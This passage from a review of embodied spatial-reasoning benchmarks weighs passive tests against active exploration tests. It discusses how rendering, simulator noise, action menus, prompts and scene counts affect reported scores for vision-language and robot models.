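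Testing on real robots costs still more. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, a blog post by someone who briefly ran a robotics competition, notes that somebody has to pay for the hardware and for resetting the scene after each attempt. *Static and Plugged* (2025) uses static scenes to avoid these costs. It covers 42 scenarios and puts 19 vision-language models and 11 robot-control models on one leaderboard.

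Passive tests are also easier to repeat and compare, because every model sees the same pictures. If two models explore a room and disagree about where the sofa is, a researcher has to check what each one saw before deciding which reasoned badly. Liu et al. and Hong et al. include passive conditions in their active benchmarks for this reason.

A passive test can also rule a model out, because better searching shouldn't help a model that can't answer from ideal evidence. The results on ActSpace-Bench support this, but the evidence has to be close to ideal and in a form the model can use. In *Theory of Space*, when Gemini 3 Pro had to identify which object's viewpoint it had been given, it scored 57.5 using a script's log of images and 68.2 after exploring for itself. The script guarantees that every object comes into view, but it doesn't necessarily collect the best views for every question.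 An unfamiliar format can also lower scores, as may have happened to the spatially trained models on ActSpace-Bench.

### Objections to active tests

Many active tests use rendered scenes, so a model might fail because the pictures are poor. To check this, Zheng and colleagues ran Qwen3.5-27B on 150 trips with and without a program that cleans up rendering flaws. Success within 5 m went from 36.7% to 36.0%, and accuracy on the questions went from 59% to 61%. This suggests that blurry or distorted rendering wasn't the main problem, at least for that model. The comparison didn't test the effect of things missing from the scenes, such as moving people and changing weather.

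Simulators can also leave out the errors real robots make. La Malfa and colleagues added errors to the robot's movements and reported position, modelled on a real robot's but twice as strong. The position errors on the models' maps then grew by 60% for Gemini 4 Argon and about 12% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) notes that existing simulation benchmarks train and test robot controllers in the same artificial world. A good score may then reflect familiarity with that world. ActSpace-Bench avoids rendered pictures but limits where a model can go.

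Coarse action menus and fixed success thresholds can also affect scores. In *Lost on Campus*, Zheng and colleagues used a program to adjust the model's final position after each trip to better match the goal picture. This moved Gemini 3 Flash about half a metre closer to the goal on average and raised its success rate within 2.5 m from 25.7% to 35.7%. The additional successes had been near misses, which a benchmark with finer movements or a looser threshold might have counted as successes without the adjustment.

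The prompt, the step budget and the memory rules are also part of the test harness, the software that runs a model through the test. Without the instruction to write down its reasoning before each action, Qwen3.5-27B took routes averaging 48.8 m instead of 14.5 m. Removing the list of navigation principles from its prompt lowered its success rate within 5 m from 34.1% to 27.3%. That drop is larger than its lead over GPT-5 mini, which scored 30.6%. In La Malfa and colleagues' test, Claude Sonnet 5.5 stopped early more often when a program stored its map, so it saw 57% of the objects instead of 78%.

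This objection applies more to comparing scores from different active benchmarks than to using those benchmarks. A real robot also has limited memory and battery life, and passive tests also depend on their settings. On VSI-Bench, for example, the choice of video frames can make the stored answer wrong. Researchers can reduce the problem by running a random walk under the same limits, as Liu and colleagues did with their eight-frame window, and by reporting how scores change when those limits change.

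Active benchmarks also tend to have few scenes. *Lost on Campus* has 15 sites at one university, La Malfa and colleagues used 16 buildings, and ActSpace-Bench has 72 scans. VSI-Bench, which is passive, has 288 videos. Running more episodes in the same places makes a score more precise but doesn't show whether it would hold in other places.

A model's active score in one kind of place can also be a poor guide to how it will explore another. Zheng and colleagues gave four of their models 150 trips through simulated buildings. Distances, step lengths and success thresholds were all one-fifth as large as outdoors. At the stricter threshold, Qwen3-VL-32B succeeded on 63.3% of the indoor trips and the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B on 44.0%. Outdoors, the smaller model did better, with 10.7% against 6.3%.
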